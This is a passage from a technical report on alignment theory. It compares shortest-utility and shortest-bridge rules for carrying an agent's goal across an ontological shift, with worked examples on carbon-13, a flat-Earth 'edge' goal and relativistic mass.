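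The principle assumes that both methods learn from the same information, which may not be true here. A bridge learns from full matches between states, which can carry far more bits than the values do. If the agent has plenty of reliable matches, it may be more likely to get the bridge right than the utility function, even though learning a bridge is the harder problem. The principle is more convincing when the agent knows how good some new situations are but not what they correspond to in its old model.

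Choosing V directly also lets the agent value things that the old model could not express. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. At first they see only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. Then they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so sharing can now mean two things, one good for both and one bad for both. A bridge that maps both kinds of sharing to the old option "share" would give them the same value, while a utility function on the new options can give them different values.

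This freedom is useful only if the rule picks the right feature. In the water example, suppose that every clear source among the shared cases was free of bacteria and every murky one was full of them. The new model might have a variable for bacteria but need a long calculation to determine how clear the water looks. The shortest V would then depend on bacteria, which is what the townspeople would want. But if the clear water had also always come through copper pipes, the shortest V might depend on copper instead.

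### Values without reasons

The shortest-utility rule uses only the numbers U gives to the shared cases, which don't show why the agent values anything. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) discusses the same difficulty in AI systems that learn what people want from their behaviour. People never get to show their attitude towards most of the things they care about, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom, and a learner's agreement with a person on every case it has seen doesn't determine what that person values in the other cases.

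De Font-Reaulx's solution relies on the fact that people value many things for the sake of other things. In his example, Miriam values being vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu. He calculates the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. If flu is worth −10 to Miriam and the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth 2. If a new strain makes the vaccine useless, being vaccinated is worth nothing. A plain utility function records only the 2, so a short V fitted to it could keep assigning value to vaccinations that no longer work. He proposes also recording the intrinsic values and dependencies behind that number, which would help an agent that uses a bridge as well.

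Colthurst's own example of missing information is a robot that is risk-averse about a resource X, meaning it prefers a certain amount to an even chance of twice as much. The robot then discovers a second resource, Y. Colthurst points out that nothing in the old goal determines whether it should be risk-averse about Y too.

Let U = √X. The functions √X, √X + Y, √X + √Y and √(X + Y) all fit the shared cases, which are the ones with no Y. Suppose the robot can choose between 9 units of Y and a 50% chance of 20. With √X + Y it gambles, and with √X + √Y it takes the 9. With √(X + Y) it takes the 9 if it has less than 16 units of X and gambles if it has more. But the shortest of the four is √X, which makes the robot indifferent to Y. The shortest function leaves out any new feature that isn't needed to fit the shared cases, and Y isn't needed because it is zero in all of them.

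### Grue goals

Even a long list of shared cases is compatible with bizarre goals. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described the equivalent problem for predictions. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we expect emeralds to keep being grue, we should expect those first examined after that date to be blue.

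Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a date by defining "bleen" in the same way with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it, so "green" would seem contrived to them.

The same trick works on the line. Suppose the agent has matched only new positions 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 with old positions 0 to 4. The goal y/10 fits these matches. So does g/10, where g equals y up to 49 and 149 − y from 50 onwards. Because g counts backwards along the far half, g/10 makes position 50 worth 9.9 and the far end worth only 5. In a language whose basic variable is g, g/10 is the shorter goal, because y/10 needs an extra clause.

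Goodman's puzzle has two standard replies based on description length. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* calls grue a "small-n effect" (2011). A language that lacks "green" can define it once and reuse the definition, so, as with any change of language, descriptions grow by at most a constant, which is negligible in large problems. The other reply, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes, is that learners who start with different languages will agree if they see enough data.

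The second reply is much weaker for goals than for predictions. After Goodman's date, people will see what colour new emeralds are, but an agent that walks to position 50 will see only what is there, not how much being there is worth. It gets no more data about V unless someone supplies more values or matches. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) also proves that the choice of language can outweigh any finite amount of data, so no fixed list of shared cases is long enough for every language.

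The agent's new model can help choose between y and g, because unlike V it has been tested against a lot of evidence. In terms of y, a step to the right always adds one. In terms of g, a step to the right adds one until 49, then jumps to 99, then starts subtracting. The model is simpler with y, so if V's length is measured given the model, V needs extra length to define g but not y. Colthurst's smoothness preference also favors y, without referring to language, since it defines nearby states by the agent's actions. A single step from 49 to 50 would raise the value of g/10 from 4.9 to 9.9.

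David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), argued that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people use. He was asking how to interpret a person's desires when perverse interpretations can fit their behaviour as well as sensible ones. He thought we should interpret people as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case life for an even number of weeks. If he is right, some languages are better than others for measuring the length of a goal. But the agent still needs to find out which properties are natural, and the variables of a successful model are probably its best guide.

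Neither smoothness nor a natural vocabulary rules out every odd goal. Consider min(y, 99 − y)/10, which rises to the middle of the line and then falls. It fits all five matches, and no step is larger than 0.1. Reversing the line and swapping left with right leaves it unchanged, so Colthurst's symmetry preference would favour it over the slope. Only its slightly greater length counts against it. An agent that adopted it would walk to the middle and stay there. One more match, between new position 60 and old position 6, would rule out both this goal and g/10. The agent already knows from U that old position 6 is worth 6, so it lacks only the match.

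## When the two rules must agree

On the line from 0 to 99, the two rules can pick different goals. This section covers what must be true of a goal for that to happen. The derivations are this report's own and use only standard facts about description length. Both models have finitely many states. φ′ is the shortest bridge that matches q on the shared cases, and V′ is the shortest utility function that fits the values of those cases.

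### Adding up lengths

A bridge that fits the matches always gives a utility function that fits the values. If φ′(s) = q(s) for a shared case s, then U(φ′(s)) = U(q(s)), which is all the shortest-utility rule asks for. So U∘φ′ is one of the candidates for V′, and V′ can't be longer than it. One way to write a program for U∘φ′ is to join a program for φ′ to a program for U, with a short instruction that feeds the output of one into the other. Therefore

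K(V′) ≤ K(U∘φ′) ≤ K(U) + K(φ′) + c,

where c is the length of that instruction and is the same for every goal and bridge. A corollary in *Complexity and Avoidance* (2022) covers the general case: the output of a fixed computable procedure is at most a constant longer than its inputs put together.

The constant c is small only if programs are self-delimiting, meaning that each marks its own end. Otherwise, nothing marks where the bridge stops and the goal begins. *Kolmogorov Complexity and the Garden of Eden Theorem* (2012) puts the extra length needed without this convention at up to twice the logarithm of the shorter length. Joining a 20-bit bridge to a 1,000-bit goal would then take up to about 9 more bits.

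We can check the inequality on the temperature example. If we write every function as an uncompressed table, the bridge from four new states to three old ones takes 4·log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3 bits, U takes 3 bits and a yes/no V takes 4 bits, so the inequality becomes 4 ≤ 9.3 + c. The gap was far larger with the 1,000 patternless old values from the previous section, where V′ took a little over 100 bits and the right-hand side was over 1,000.

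### Which goals a bridge can produce

Suppose V fits the shared cases and each bridge maps every new state to a single old state. Then V = U∘φ for some fitting bridge φ exactly when every value of V is also a value of U. The condition is necessary because U∘φ only takes values that U takes. It is sufficient because we can let φ equal q on the shared cases and send every other new state s to any old state whose utility under U is V(s).

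If bridges can return probabilities over old states, V only has to stay between U's lowest and highest values, because an average of U's values can't leave that range. For a value v in that range, the bridge gives the best old state the probability (v − min U)/(max U − min U) and the worst old state the rest. In the temperature example, a bridge that returns "30% right, 70% cold" gives V(s₄) = 0.3. V(s₄) = 1.2 is impossible because it would need a probability of 120%.

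So a bridge can never rate a new state above the best old one, a limit the shortest-utility rule doesn't have. An agent already certain of the best old outcome would refuse any gamble with even a one-in-a-million chance of something worse, whatever new outcome was on offer. This is reassuring if the worry is that the agent will become obsessed with some strange new state, but a drawback if the new model reveals something much better than anything in the old one.

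The two rules therefore differ in two ways. V′ may take values that U never takes, and the shortest-bridge rule minimises K(φ) instead of K(U∘φ). *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for language models that break a problem into subproblems. One learner looks for the shortest rule that predicts the next piece of text from everything written so far. The other looks for the shortest rule that predicts it from the current subproblem alone, without counting the length of the step that cuts the text down to that subproblem. The shortest-bridge rule likewise does not count the length of U.

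Yang and colleagues prove that if the learner with the full text finds a shorter rule than the other learner, that rule must use something outside the subproblem. The rule will get some subproblem right in its original setting but wrong when that subproblem appears alone. Similarly, for goals, if V′ is shorter than U∘φ for every bridge φ that fits, V′ must give some new state a value that U never gives. If V′ uses only U's values, it also comes from a bridge, though perhaps not the shortest one.

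### When every old state has its own value

If U gives every old state a different value, the value identifies the state. Each V that uses only U's values then comes from exactly one bridge, which sends s to the old state whose value is V(s). A program can compute this bridge from V, U and a look-up instruction, so K(φ) ≤ K(V) + K(U) + c, where c now also covers the look-up instruction. Combined with the earlier inequality, this means K(φ) and K(V) differ by at most K(U) + c. If both lengths are measured given U, they differ by at most c. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the same effect for any object with two encodings, where a computable one-to-one translation between them changes K by at most a constant.

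The rules must agree if both measure length given U, V can use only U's values, and the shortest bridge, φ′, is more than 2c bits shorter than every other fitting bridge. Turning φ′ into the utility function U∘φ′ adds at most c bits, and so does turning any rival utility function into its own bridge. If a rival were as short as U∘φ′, its bridge would be at most 2c bits longer than φ′, which contradicts the assumption. So V′ = U∘φ′.

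If neither rule takes U as given, the lead must exceed 2K(U) + 2c bits. With K(U) = 20 and c = 10, that is 60 bits, which a good bridge might reach. For a patternless yes/no goal on 1,000 states, it would be over 2,000 bits (and such a goal couldn't give every state its own value anyway), so the guarantee is useful mainly for simple goals.

Without such a lead, the winners can be different functions even if every old state has its own value. Take five old states:

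| Old state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 16 |

The agent knows that new states 1, 2 and 3 match old states 1, 2 and 3, and it needs a value for new state 4. Length is measured in characters of a Python expression, as a stand-in for bits. The shortest bridge is `s`, which gives new state 4 a value of 14 by mapping it to old state 4. The shortest utility function is `2**s`, which gives new state 4 a value of 16. U also assigns 16, but to old state 5.

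Subtracting 2 from every value of U gives 0, 2, 6, 12 and 14. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best. Here it does change which expression is shortest, because the values 0, 2 and 6 fit `s*s-s`, which is one character shorter than `2**s-2`. New state 4 is now worth 12, the same as old state 4, so the two rules agree.

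The one-character gap is specific to Python, but the example still shows a weakness of the shortest-utility rule, which can produce different goals from two ways of writing the same preferences. The shortest-bridge rule avoids this problem if it measures K(φ) without U.

The one-to-one match fails when bridges can return probabilities. If three old states have utilities 0, 1 and 2, a new state with utility 1 could correspond to the middle state or to an equal chance of each of the other two.

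### What the shared cases rule out

With n shared cases and m old states, there are mⁿ possible matchings, so the matching carries at most n·log₂ m bits. If U has k distinct values, the values carry at most n·log₂ k bits. For seven shared cases, six old states and a yes/no goal, these limits are about 18 bits and 7 bits. They are equal only if every old state has its own value.

A rough count shows how much the extra bits help to catch short but wrong patterns. At most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions can have a description of ten bits or fewer. Suppose a wrong bridge is equally likely to send a shared case to any of the six old states. It then matches all seven cases with probability 1 in 279,936, so we should expect fewer than 0.004 wrong bridges of ten bits or fewer to fit by chance. A wrong yes/no goal fits with probability 1 in 128, so about eight could fit by chance. Real programs don't produce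 random outputs, but the difference is large enough that the estimate is still informative.

The worst outcome occurs when all the shared cases have the same value v. V′ is then constant, apart from ties and quirks of the language, because every candidate program must contain enough information to produce v, and the function V(s) = v needs almost nothing else. With a constant V′, the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

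This could easily happen in de Blanc's corridor. Suppose the agent has confirmed only that new places 1, 2 and 3 match old places 1, 2 and 3. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so all three are worth 0 and V′ is 0 everywhere. The bridge min(s, 4) fits the same matches but makes the right end worth 1, so the agent still has a reason to go there. It also makes the place next to the end worth 1, which is the flaw noted earlier. Stuart Armstrong's formalism avoids this problem because every old environment has a counterpart among the shared cases, so a goal that is constant on the shared cases is constant everywhere.

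Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar empty answer when inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. The observer has to split the behaviour into a goal and a method of planning. Applying a planner to a goal adds little length, so no split can be much shorter than the behaviour. One of the simplest splits is therefore a goal that values everything at 0, paired with a planner that ignores the goal and repeats the behaviour. They conclude that simplicity can't replace assumptions about what people value. An agent going through an ontological shift is better off than this observer because it already knows the old goal.

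### Counting the old goal as known

If the agent measures length given U, as the previous section suggested, describing V = U∘φ takes only the bridge and the instruction to combine the two, so

K(V | U) ≤ K(φ) + c.

This limits how many rivals the faithful goal has. In the example with 1,000 patternless values and a 20-bit bridge, if c = 10, a rival can be at most 30 bits long, and there are at most 2³⁰ functions that short. If the agent has confirmed 100 patternless yes/no values, each unrelated rival matches them all with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the chance that any rival does is below 2⁻⁷⁰, or about one in 10²¹. With only 20 confirmed values, about 1,000 rivals could match by luck.

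Counting U as known doesn't help when the shared cases all have the same value, because the constant function is still shorter than any function that has to include the bridge. It also doesn't exclude rival functions that fit the shared cases for a reason. Yang and colleagues describe a learner that must recognise whether two marked points lie opposite each other on a ring. The points are opposite each other in every positive training example and on separate rings in every negative one, so the simpler rule "are the points connected?" classifies every training example correctly. More examples of the same kind wouldn't show that this rule is wrong, but a single ring with the points close together would.

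Their experiments suggest that restricting the form of the answer can help here. They trained both learners on arithmetic expressions that unfold into chains of subproblems, and both were almost perfect on new expressions of the lengths they had trained on. When the computation was 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the learner that saw only the current subproblem got 99.3% right, while the learner that saw everything got 24.5%. The restriction worked because the correct answers depended only on the current subproblem.

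A bridge also restricts the new goal to the form U∘φ. By analogy, this should protect the agent from shortcuts if the right goal has that form and φ is simple. If the right goal takes values outside U's range, no number of correct matches will help.

### Goals that make disagreement likely

The two rules are likely to disagree when a goal has few distinct values, because many old states are then interchangeable under the shortest-utility rule and each shared case excludes few candidates. A designer can check this before any shift by counting the values of U. The rules are also likely to disagree when the shared cases don't test the goal, either because they all have the same value or because they leave out the things the agent values most. The agent can check this once it has a list of matches, and it can look for a match that would fill the gap before it commits to a new goal.

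New states that are better than any old one are harder to guard against. The old goal and the shared cases contain no information about how good such states are, so neither the agent nor its designer can find them by inspecting U and q, and someone has to look at the new states and judge them.

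## Three cases where the rules choose different goals

Ordinary goals can easily meet these conditions. The three goals here are to make diamond, to reach the edge of the Earth and to gather as much mass as possible. In each case, a well-known discovery replaces the model the goal was written in. The examples come from other writers, but the formal versions, the lengths and the results are this report's own.

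The lengths are rough. A formula counts as one unit for each variable, number or operation, and brackets don't count. A look-up table counts as two units per entry, plus one for the variable it looks up. A different programming language could easily reverse a gap of a unit or two.

### Carbon-13

The diamond maximiser is a thought experiment from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. The agent tries to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, which it measures by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In Stuart Armstrong's version, the agent has only ever handled carbon-12 and then comes across carbon-13, which has an extra neutron.

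Suppose the old model has six kinds of atom, none of which has parts. Both models can describe bonds, so the goal comes down to which atoms count as carbon, and we can let U be 1 for carbon and 0 for the other five. The new model describes an atom by its number of protons, Z, and its number of neutrons, N. The agent has matched the seven kinds of atom that make up nearly all of its samples:

| Atom | Z | N | Old element | Value |
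|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen-1 | 1 | 0 | hydrogen | 0 |
| Carbon-12 | 6 | 6 | carbon | 1 |
| Nitrogen-14 | 7 | 7 | nitrogen | 0 |
| Oxygen-16 | 8 | 8 | oxygen | 0 |
| Fluorine-19 | 9 | 10 | fluorine | 0 |
| Chlorine-35 | 17 | 18 | chlorine | 0 |
| Chlorine-37 | 17 | 20 | chlorine | 0 |

Carbon-13 has Z = 6 and N = 7. It makes up about 1% of natural carbon, and the agent has no match for it.

Two utility functions tie for the shortest, at three units each. One is Z = 6, which gives an atom a value of 1 if it has six protons and 0 otherwise. The other is N = 6, which does the same for neutrons. Carbon-13 is worth as much as carbon-12 under Z = 6 but is worthless under N = 6, because it has seven neutrons. Boron-11, which has five protons and six neutrons, is worth as much as carbon-12 under N = 6. An agent that adopted N = 6 would sort the carbon-13 out of its raw material and count any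 boron-11 in its crystals as carbon.

A chemist would choose Z = 6 because the number of protons determines how an atom bonds. But the shortest-utility rule compares only values and lengths, so this fact doesn't break the tie. Letting the program call U doesn't break it either, because the program would also need a bridge, and every bridge that fits is longer than three units. A match for boron-11 would break the tie, since boron is worth 0, but the old model has no boron.

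The shortest-bridge rule has to reproduce all six element names. If its table looks up Z, it needs six entries, because both chlorines have 17 protons. If it looks up N, it needs seven. So the candidates are:

| Candidate | Units | Carbon-13 | Boron-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function Z = 6 | 3 | worth 1 | worth 0 |
| Utility function N = 6 | 3 | worth 0 | worth 1 |
| Bridge that looks up Z | 13 | carbon, worth 1 | no entry |
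| Bridge that looks up N | 15 | nitrogen, worth 0 | carbon, worth 1 |

The bridge that looks up Z wins, and carbon-13 counts as carbon.

Its lead disappears if the language lets a table end with "otherwise, chlorine", because both tables then shrink to five entries and a default. Adding bromine to the shared cases restores the lead. Natural bromine is a nearly even mixture of bromine-79 and bromine-81, and a table can have only one default, so the table that looks up N still has to list chlorine or bromine twice. The lead would be large with many elements that have several common isotopes.

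The bridge's answer seems sensible, but it depends on chlorine, which the agent doesn't care about. If the old chemists had noticed that chlorine atoms come in two weights and named them separately, the table that looks up Z would no longer fit, because Z = 17 would need two entries. Adding a table for the two chlorines would bring that bridge to 17 units, so the shortest bridge would be the one that looks up N, at 15. That bridge sends carbon-13 to nitrogen, so the agent would throw carbon-13 away, even though nothing about carbon or the agent's goal has changed.

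So chlorine shows how the old model classified atoms, not what its goal was. The builders wrote the goal in a vocabulary that never distinguished atoms by their neutrons, which is some evidence about what they meant by "carbon". But the old chemists gave both chlorines one name because they couldn't tell them apart, so we can't infer that they wouldn't have cared about the difference if they had known about it.

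Prediction error is a better reason for counting carbon-13 as carbon. Carbon-13 usually forms four bonds, and the old model predicts four for carbon and three for nitrogen, so a bridge that maps carbon-13 to nitrogen gets its chemistry wrong, however the two chlorines are named. In the version with two names for chlorine, de Blanc's criterion would reject the table that looks up N as soon as the agent had seen how carbon-13 behaves.

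Even this settles only how carbon-13 behaves. A jeweller making diamond rings would be happy with carbon-13, but someone making certain diamond quantum sensors might not be, because its nuclei are weakly magnetic and can disturb the sensor. Armstrong thinks the carbon question has no answer unless wider goals like these settle it.

### The edge of the Earth

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the example of someone who thinks the Earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. He used it in an argument about whether more intelligent agents end up with simpler goals, but it is also a good test of the two rules. He suggested several things the person might want after learning that the Earth is round, including going into space and reaching the poles.

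Suppose the old model is a flat disc centred on the North Pole. It describes each place by a direction from the centre and a distance r, measured in degrees of about 111 km. The new model is a globe, on which each place has a latitude and a longitude. For every place anyone has visited, r is 90 minus the latitude, where southern latitudes are negative. The Equator is at r = 90 and the rim at r = 180. The utility function U is 1 at the rim and 0 everywhere else.

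Suppose travellers have been everywhere between 70° north and 35° south. The shared cases then run from r = 20 to r = 125, and U gives 0 to all of them. The main candidates are:

| Candidate | Units | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function 0 | 1 | nothing |
| Utility function U(90 − latitude) | 4 | the South Pole |
| Bridge r = 90 − latitude | 3 | the South Pole |
| Bridge r = min(90 − latitude, 125) | 5 | nothing |

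The agent gives up its goal under the shortest-utility rule, but under the shortest-bridge rule it goes to the South Pole, because the latitude there is −90 and the formula gives r = 180.

The second utility function in the table can call U without adding to its length, but it is still four units long, compared with one. Using K(V | U) instead of K(V) therefore doesn't change the result here. Further exploration can't help either, because no place matches the rim.

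The shortest-utility rule would have dropped the goal even if the edge existed, as long as nobody had been there yet. Perhaps the agent should stop wanting to reach an edge that doesn't exist, but the rule doesn't drop the goal for that reason. Suppose engineers in 1950 had built an agent to put a person on the Moon, and the agent switched to a new theory of physics before the first landing. If its shared cases were all situations that had actually occurred, they would all be worth 0, and the agent would have stopped trying to get anyone there. Goals to do something for the first time are especially vulnerable to this failure.

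The South Pole isn't a convincing substitute for the edge, because the ground there continues in every direction instead of stopping. The pole shares only the edge's old coordinate, and only because the disc was centred on the North Pole. If the disc were centred on Jerusalem, a bridge that kept distances from the centre would send the agent to the point 180° from Jerusalem, in the South Pacific.

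The two bridges are also close in length, differing by only two units. The longer one, with a cap of 125, fits every known place, and under it no place on the globe corresponds to the rim, so the agent again wants nothing. The shorter one leads the agent to Antarctica.

A small change to the goal makes the rules agree. Suppose the person valued getting as far out as possible, so that U equals r. The shared cases would then have values from 20 to 125, and both the shortest utility function that fits them and the shortest bridge would give 90 − latitude. Both rules would send the agent to the South Pole, and this time the result seems fair, since no place on Earth is further from the North Pole. The values in the shared cases now rise toward the valued place, whereas the shared cases give no sign of a goal that only reaching the rim would satisfy.

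#### What the travel times show

The shortest bridge looks much worse once we ask it to predict something. On the globe, the circles of latitude shrink again south of the Equator. On the disc, they keep growing. A ship sailing due east therefore covers more ground on the disc than on the globe, and the ratio gets worse the further south it is:

| Latitude | Disc distance ÷ true distance |
|---|---|
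| 45° north | 1.11 |
| Equator | 1.57 |
| 35° south | 2.66 |
| 60° south | 5.24 |
| 80° south | 17.1 |

A voyage of ten degrees of longitude at 60° south is about 556 km long and takes a ship 28 hours at 20 km an hour. If we use the bridge to translate the start and finish into the old model, that model predicts a voyage of about 2,900 km and six days.

A two-part code measures these errors in bits. Suppose the natural logarithm of the sailing time for a given distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that times vary by about 20%. With the bridge, each recorded voyage due east then takes about 0.2 extra bits to encode at 45° north, 3.7 at the Equator and 17 at 35° south. Ten voyages at 35° south take over 170 extra bits, far more than it takes to write down either bridge in the table.

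However, this penalty doesn't help the agent choose between bridges that match the places people have visited, because they all predict the same wrong times for voyages between those places. The bridges differ only south of 35°, where the errors become extreme. A walk round the South Pole at a distance of 100 metres is about 630 metres long, but the bridge maps it to a full circuit of the rim, about 126,000 km. If the old model assigns zero probability to completing that circuit in ten minutes, de Blanc's divergence is infinite.

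No bridge can avoid this problem altogether. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology implies that any continuous map from a globe to a flat disc sends some pair of exactly opposite points to the same place. So a bridge must either have a jump in it, as the one above does at the South Pole, or map two places 20,000 km apart to the same point. Either way, the old model will make some absurd predictions about travel.

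Errors this large should make the agent stop and ask its builders, but an agent that looked only at its average error might miss them. If most of its voyages were in the North Atlantic, the bridge would seem to work well, because the disc is a good map of the region around its centre. The errors grow without limit towards the rim, which is the only part of the disc that the agent values. A better check would measure the error at the new states that the translated goal values most, even if the agent has little experience of them.

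### Mass

Sometimes an old term has more than one good counterpart. The philosopher Hartry Field made this argument about the word "mass" in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* introduces the idea with a simpler example. Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight, and people used "heavier than" almost entirely for things on the surface of the Earth, where an object with more mass also weighs more. A 5 kg stone on the Moon has more mass than a 1 kg stone on Earth but weighs less. Field thinks there is no fact about which stone was "heavier" in the old sense. The old use of the word fits both relations, and no third relation fits it better.

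Field says that Einstein then did to "mass" what Newton had done to "heavier than". Relativity has two quantities that could be Newton's mass. Rest mass, m, is the mass that someone moving along with an object would measure. Relativistic mass is γm, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). It equals the object's momentum divided by its velocity, v, and also its energy divided by c². At everyday speeds, the two masses are almost identical. A 1 kg object moving at 300 metres per second has about half a nanogram more relativistic mass than rest mass.

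At higher speeds they come apart. Suppose two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, approach each other at 0.6c and stick together. At this speed γ is 1.25, so each has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. Energy is conserved and the merged body is at rest, so its rest mass is 2.5 kg. (Real bodies would not stick together. The extra half kilogram corresponds to the energy of about 11 megatons of TNT.)

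In Newtonian physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* explains, an object's mass changes only if someone removes a part or attaches one. Fleisner (2012), in *La referencia del término de magnitud física “masa”*, lists what classical physicists say about mass. Three of her items are that it doesn't depend on motion, that the masses of separate objects add up, and that the total in an isolated system stays constant. Each quantity in relativity that could play the role of "total mass" lacks one of these properties:

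| Quantity | Before | After | Adds up | Same for every observer | Conserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rest masses | 2 kg | 2.5 kg | yes | yes | no |
| Total relativistic mass | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg | yes | no | yes |
| Rest mass of the pair as a whole | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg | no | yes | yes |

An observer riding on one of the bodies would calculate a total relativistic mass of 3.125 kg before and after the collision. The pair's rest mass is 2.5 kg for every observer, which is more than the two 1 kg masses combined because it includes the energy of the bodies' motion towards each other.

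No bridge can keep all three properties and still agree with a weighing scale. If mass doesn't depend on motion, each moving body must correspond to an old body of 1 kg, because that is what it weighs at rest. If masses add up, the pair has a mass of 2 kg. But a scale would show 2.5 kg for the merged body before it lost any heat. Counting protons and neutrons, as Newton's definition of mass as the quantity of matter might suggest, also disagrees with the scale, even though the collision doesn't change their total. A helium atom has about 0.7% less mass than four hydrogen atoms, which together contain the same number of these particles.

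#### Which quantity the agent would pursue

Suppose an agent's goal is to get as much mass as possible into a sealed chamber, so that U is the total Newtonian mass inside. The shared cases are objects at everyday speeds, weighed to one part in a billion, and all three quantities fit them. The shortest utility function depends on which quantities the new model names. Here are the lengths in units where c = 1, with E for an object's energy and p for its momentum:

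| Quantity | If the model names m and v | If the model names E and p |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rest masses | 2 | 7 |
| Total relativistic mass | 8 | 2 |
| Rest mass of everything as a whole | 21 | 8 |

The two-unit formula is Σm in the first column and ΣE in the second, where each object's rest mass has to be calculated as √(E² − p²). Both sets of variables describe the same physics, but a simulator that stores each particle's energy and momentum would give the agent a different goal from one that stores its rest mass and velocity.

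Asking which vocabulary physicists prefer may not settle the matter, because they disagree. Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, says that modern relativity has only one mass, which does not vary with velocity. That would favour the sum of the rest masses. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defines mass as a body's resistance to acceleration. Since this resistance grows with speed, he considers relativistic mass an integral part of the theory alongside rest mass. A model that followed him would have a name for both kinds of mass, and the two goals would tie at two units.

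Petkov's definition doesn't give a single number either. *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (Rivadulla, 2004) gives the force needed to accelerate a moving body as γ³ma along its direction of travel and γma at right angles to it. At 0.6c, a 1 kg body resists a push from behind as if it were 1.95 kg, and a push from the side as if it were 1.25 kg.

If the agent chooses a bridge by length alone, its choice depends on the vocabulary in the same way. In a model with variables for m and v, the shortest bridge keeps both numbers, and the two rules agree on the sum of the rest masses. They can disagree if the bridge must also give accurate predictions. Suppose a 1 kg body moving at 0.6c hits a stationary 1 kg body and sticks to it. In relativity, the merged body moves at c/3. If the bridge uses rest mass, the old model predicts 0.3c. If it uses relativistic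 mass, the moving body has a mass of 1.25 kg, and the old model correctly predicts 0.75c ÷ 2.25 = c/3. It also predicts the correct total relativistic mass.

This works for every collision in which the bodies stick together, because Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, is exactly right if the mass is relativistic. If an agent mostly experiences such collisions at high speed, a two-part code will soon be shorter with the bridge that uses relativistic mass, even though that bridge's formula is six units longer. The shortest-utility rule doesn't depend on how well the old model predicts, so it still chooses the sum of the rest masses.

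The bridge that uses relativistic mass does worse in other tests. The old model predicts that pushing a body doesn't change its mass. This is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass, so an agent that mostly fires engines has a reason to prefer the bridge that uses rest mass. But that bridge overestimates the speed gained from firing the engines by more than the relativistic-mass bridge does. As with the spaceship's speed, the result depends on which kind of prediction counts most in the score.

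The two goals lead to different behaviour. If two bodies in the chamber are already flying towards each other at 0.6c, an agent that values the sum of their rest masses gains half a kilogram by letting them collide, while an agent that values their relativistic mass gains nothing. If the bodies are at rest and there is a powerful laser outside the chamber, the agent that values relativistic mass gains half a kilogram as soon as the laser has accelerated them to 0.6c, but the agent that values rest mass gains nothing until they hit something.

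A Newtonian builder would have found both plans baffling, because in the old model neither speeding bodies up nor smashing them together adds mass. The only way to get more mass into the chamber was to bring in more matter. If the builder wanted the matter, neither translation is right, and counting particles would be closer to the purpose even though it disagrees with the scale. If the builder was using mass to check for leaks, conservation was the important property, and relativistic mass is the better choice. If the builder was using mass to label objects, the labels should stay the same when the objects move, which favours rest mass.

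#### Did "mass" already mean one of them?

The problem may be avoidable if Newton's word "mass" already referred to one of the quantities. Field denies this in a passage that Rivadulla quotes, saying that "mass" partially denoted both and so "didn't fully (or determinately) denote either". The philosopher John Earman replied in 1977 that there was strong evidence that Newton's word denoted rest mass, and Rivadulla agrees. In relativity, rest mass is the length of the vector that combines an object's energy and momentum, and it has the same value for every observer. Rivadulla argues that it is therefore an intrinsic property of the object, as mass was for Newton, and that the word kept its reference when the theory changed.

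Rivadulla's argument is strong for a single object but weaker for a goal about a total, because a total of rest masses isn't conserved, and Newtonians relied on conservation as much as on invariance. The total also depends on how the model divides things into objects. A box of hot gas has slightly more rest mass than its molecules have in total, so an agent could raise its score by drawing the boundaries differently. Even if "mass" did refer to rest mass all along, the builder may have chosen it for a property that rest mass turned out not to have.

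If Field is right, neither rule describes the old goal accurately, because each replaces it with a single utility function. He thinks the old comparison is still determinate when both readings agree. An object with both more mass and more weight than another was definitely heavier in the old sense. In the chamber, adding a third 1 kg body is therefore a definite improvement, because it raises the total on either reading. Letting the two moving bodies collide is not a definite improvement, because it raises only the sum of the rest masses.

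An agent could follow this partial ranking and ask its builders about everything else, but it could still choose strange plans. Using the laser to speed the bodies up and then letting them collide raises the total from 2 kg to 2.5 kg on both readings, so it counts as a definite improvement even though no matter is added.

Field's approach also assumes that the old word had something to refer to. Landig (2014), in *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds*, argues that theories of partial reference face a weaker form of the "no-failures-of-reference" problem. The worry is that such theories make it too easy for a term from a discarded theory to count as referring to something. Bridges have a similar defect. The shortest bridge identified "the edge of the Earth" with the South Pole, even though the phrase had no good candidate for its referent, unlike "mass", which had at least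 two.

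## When the shortest answer runs through the sensors

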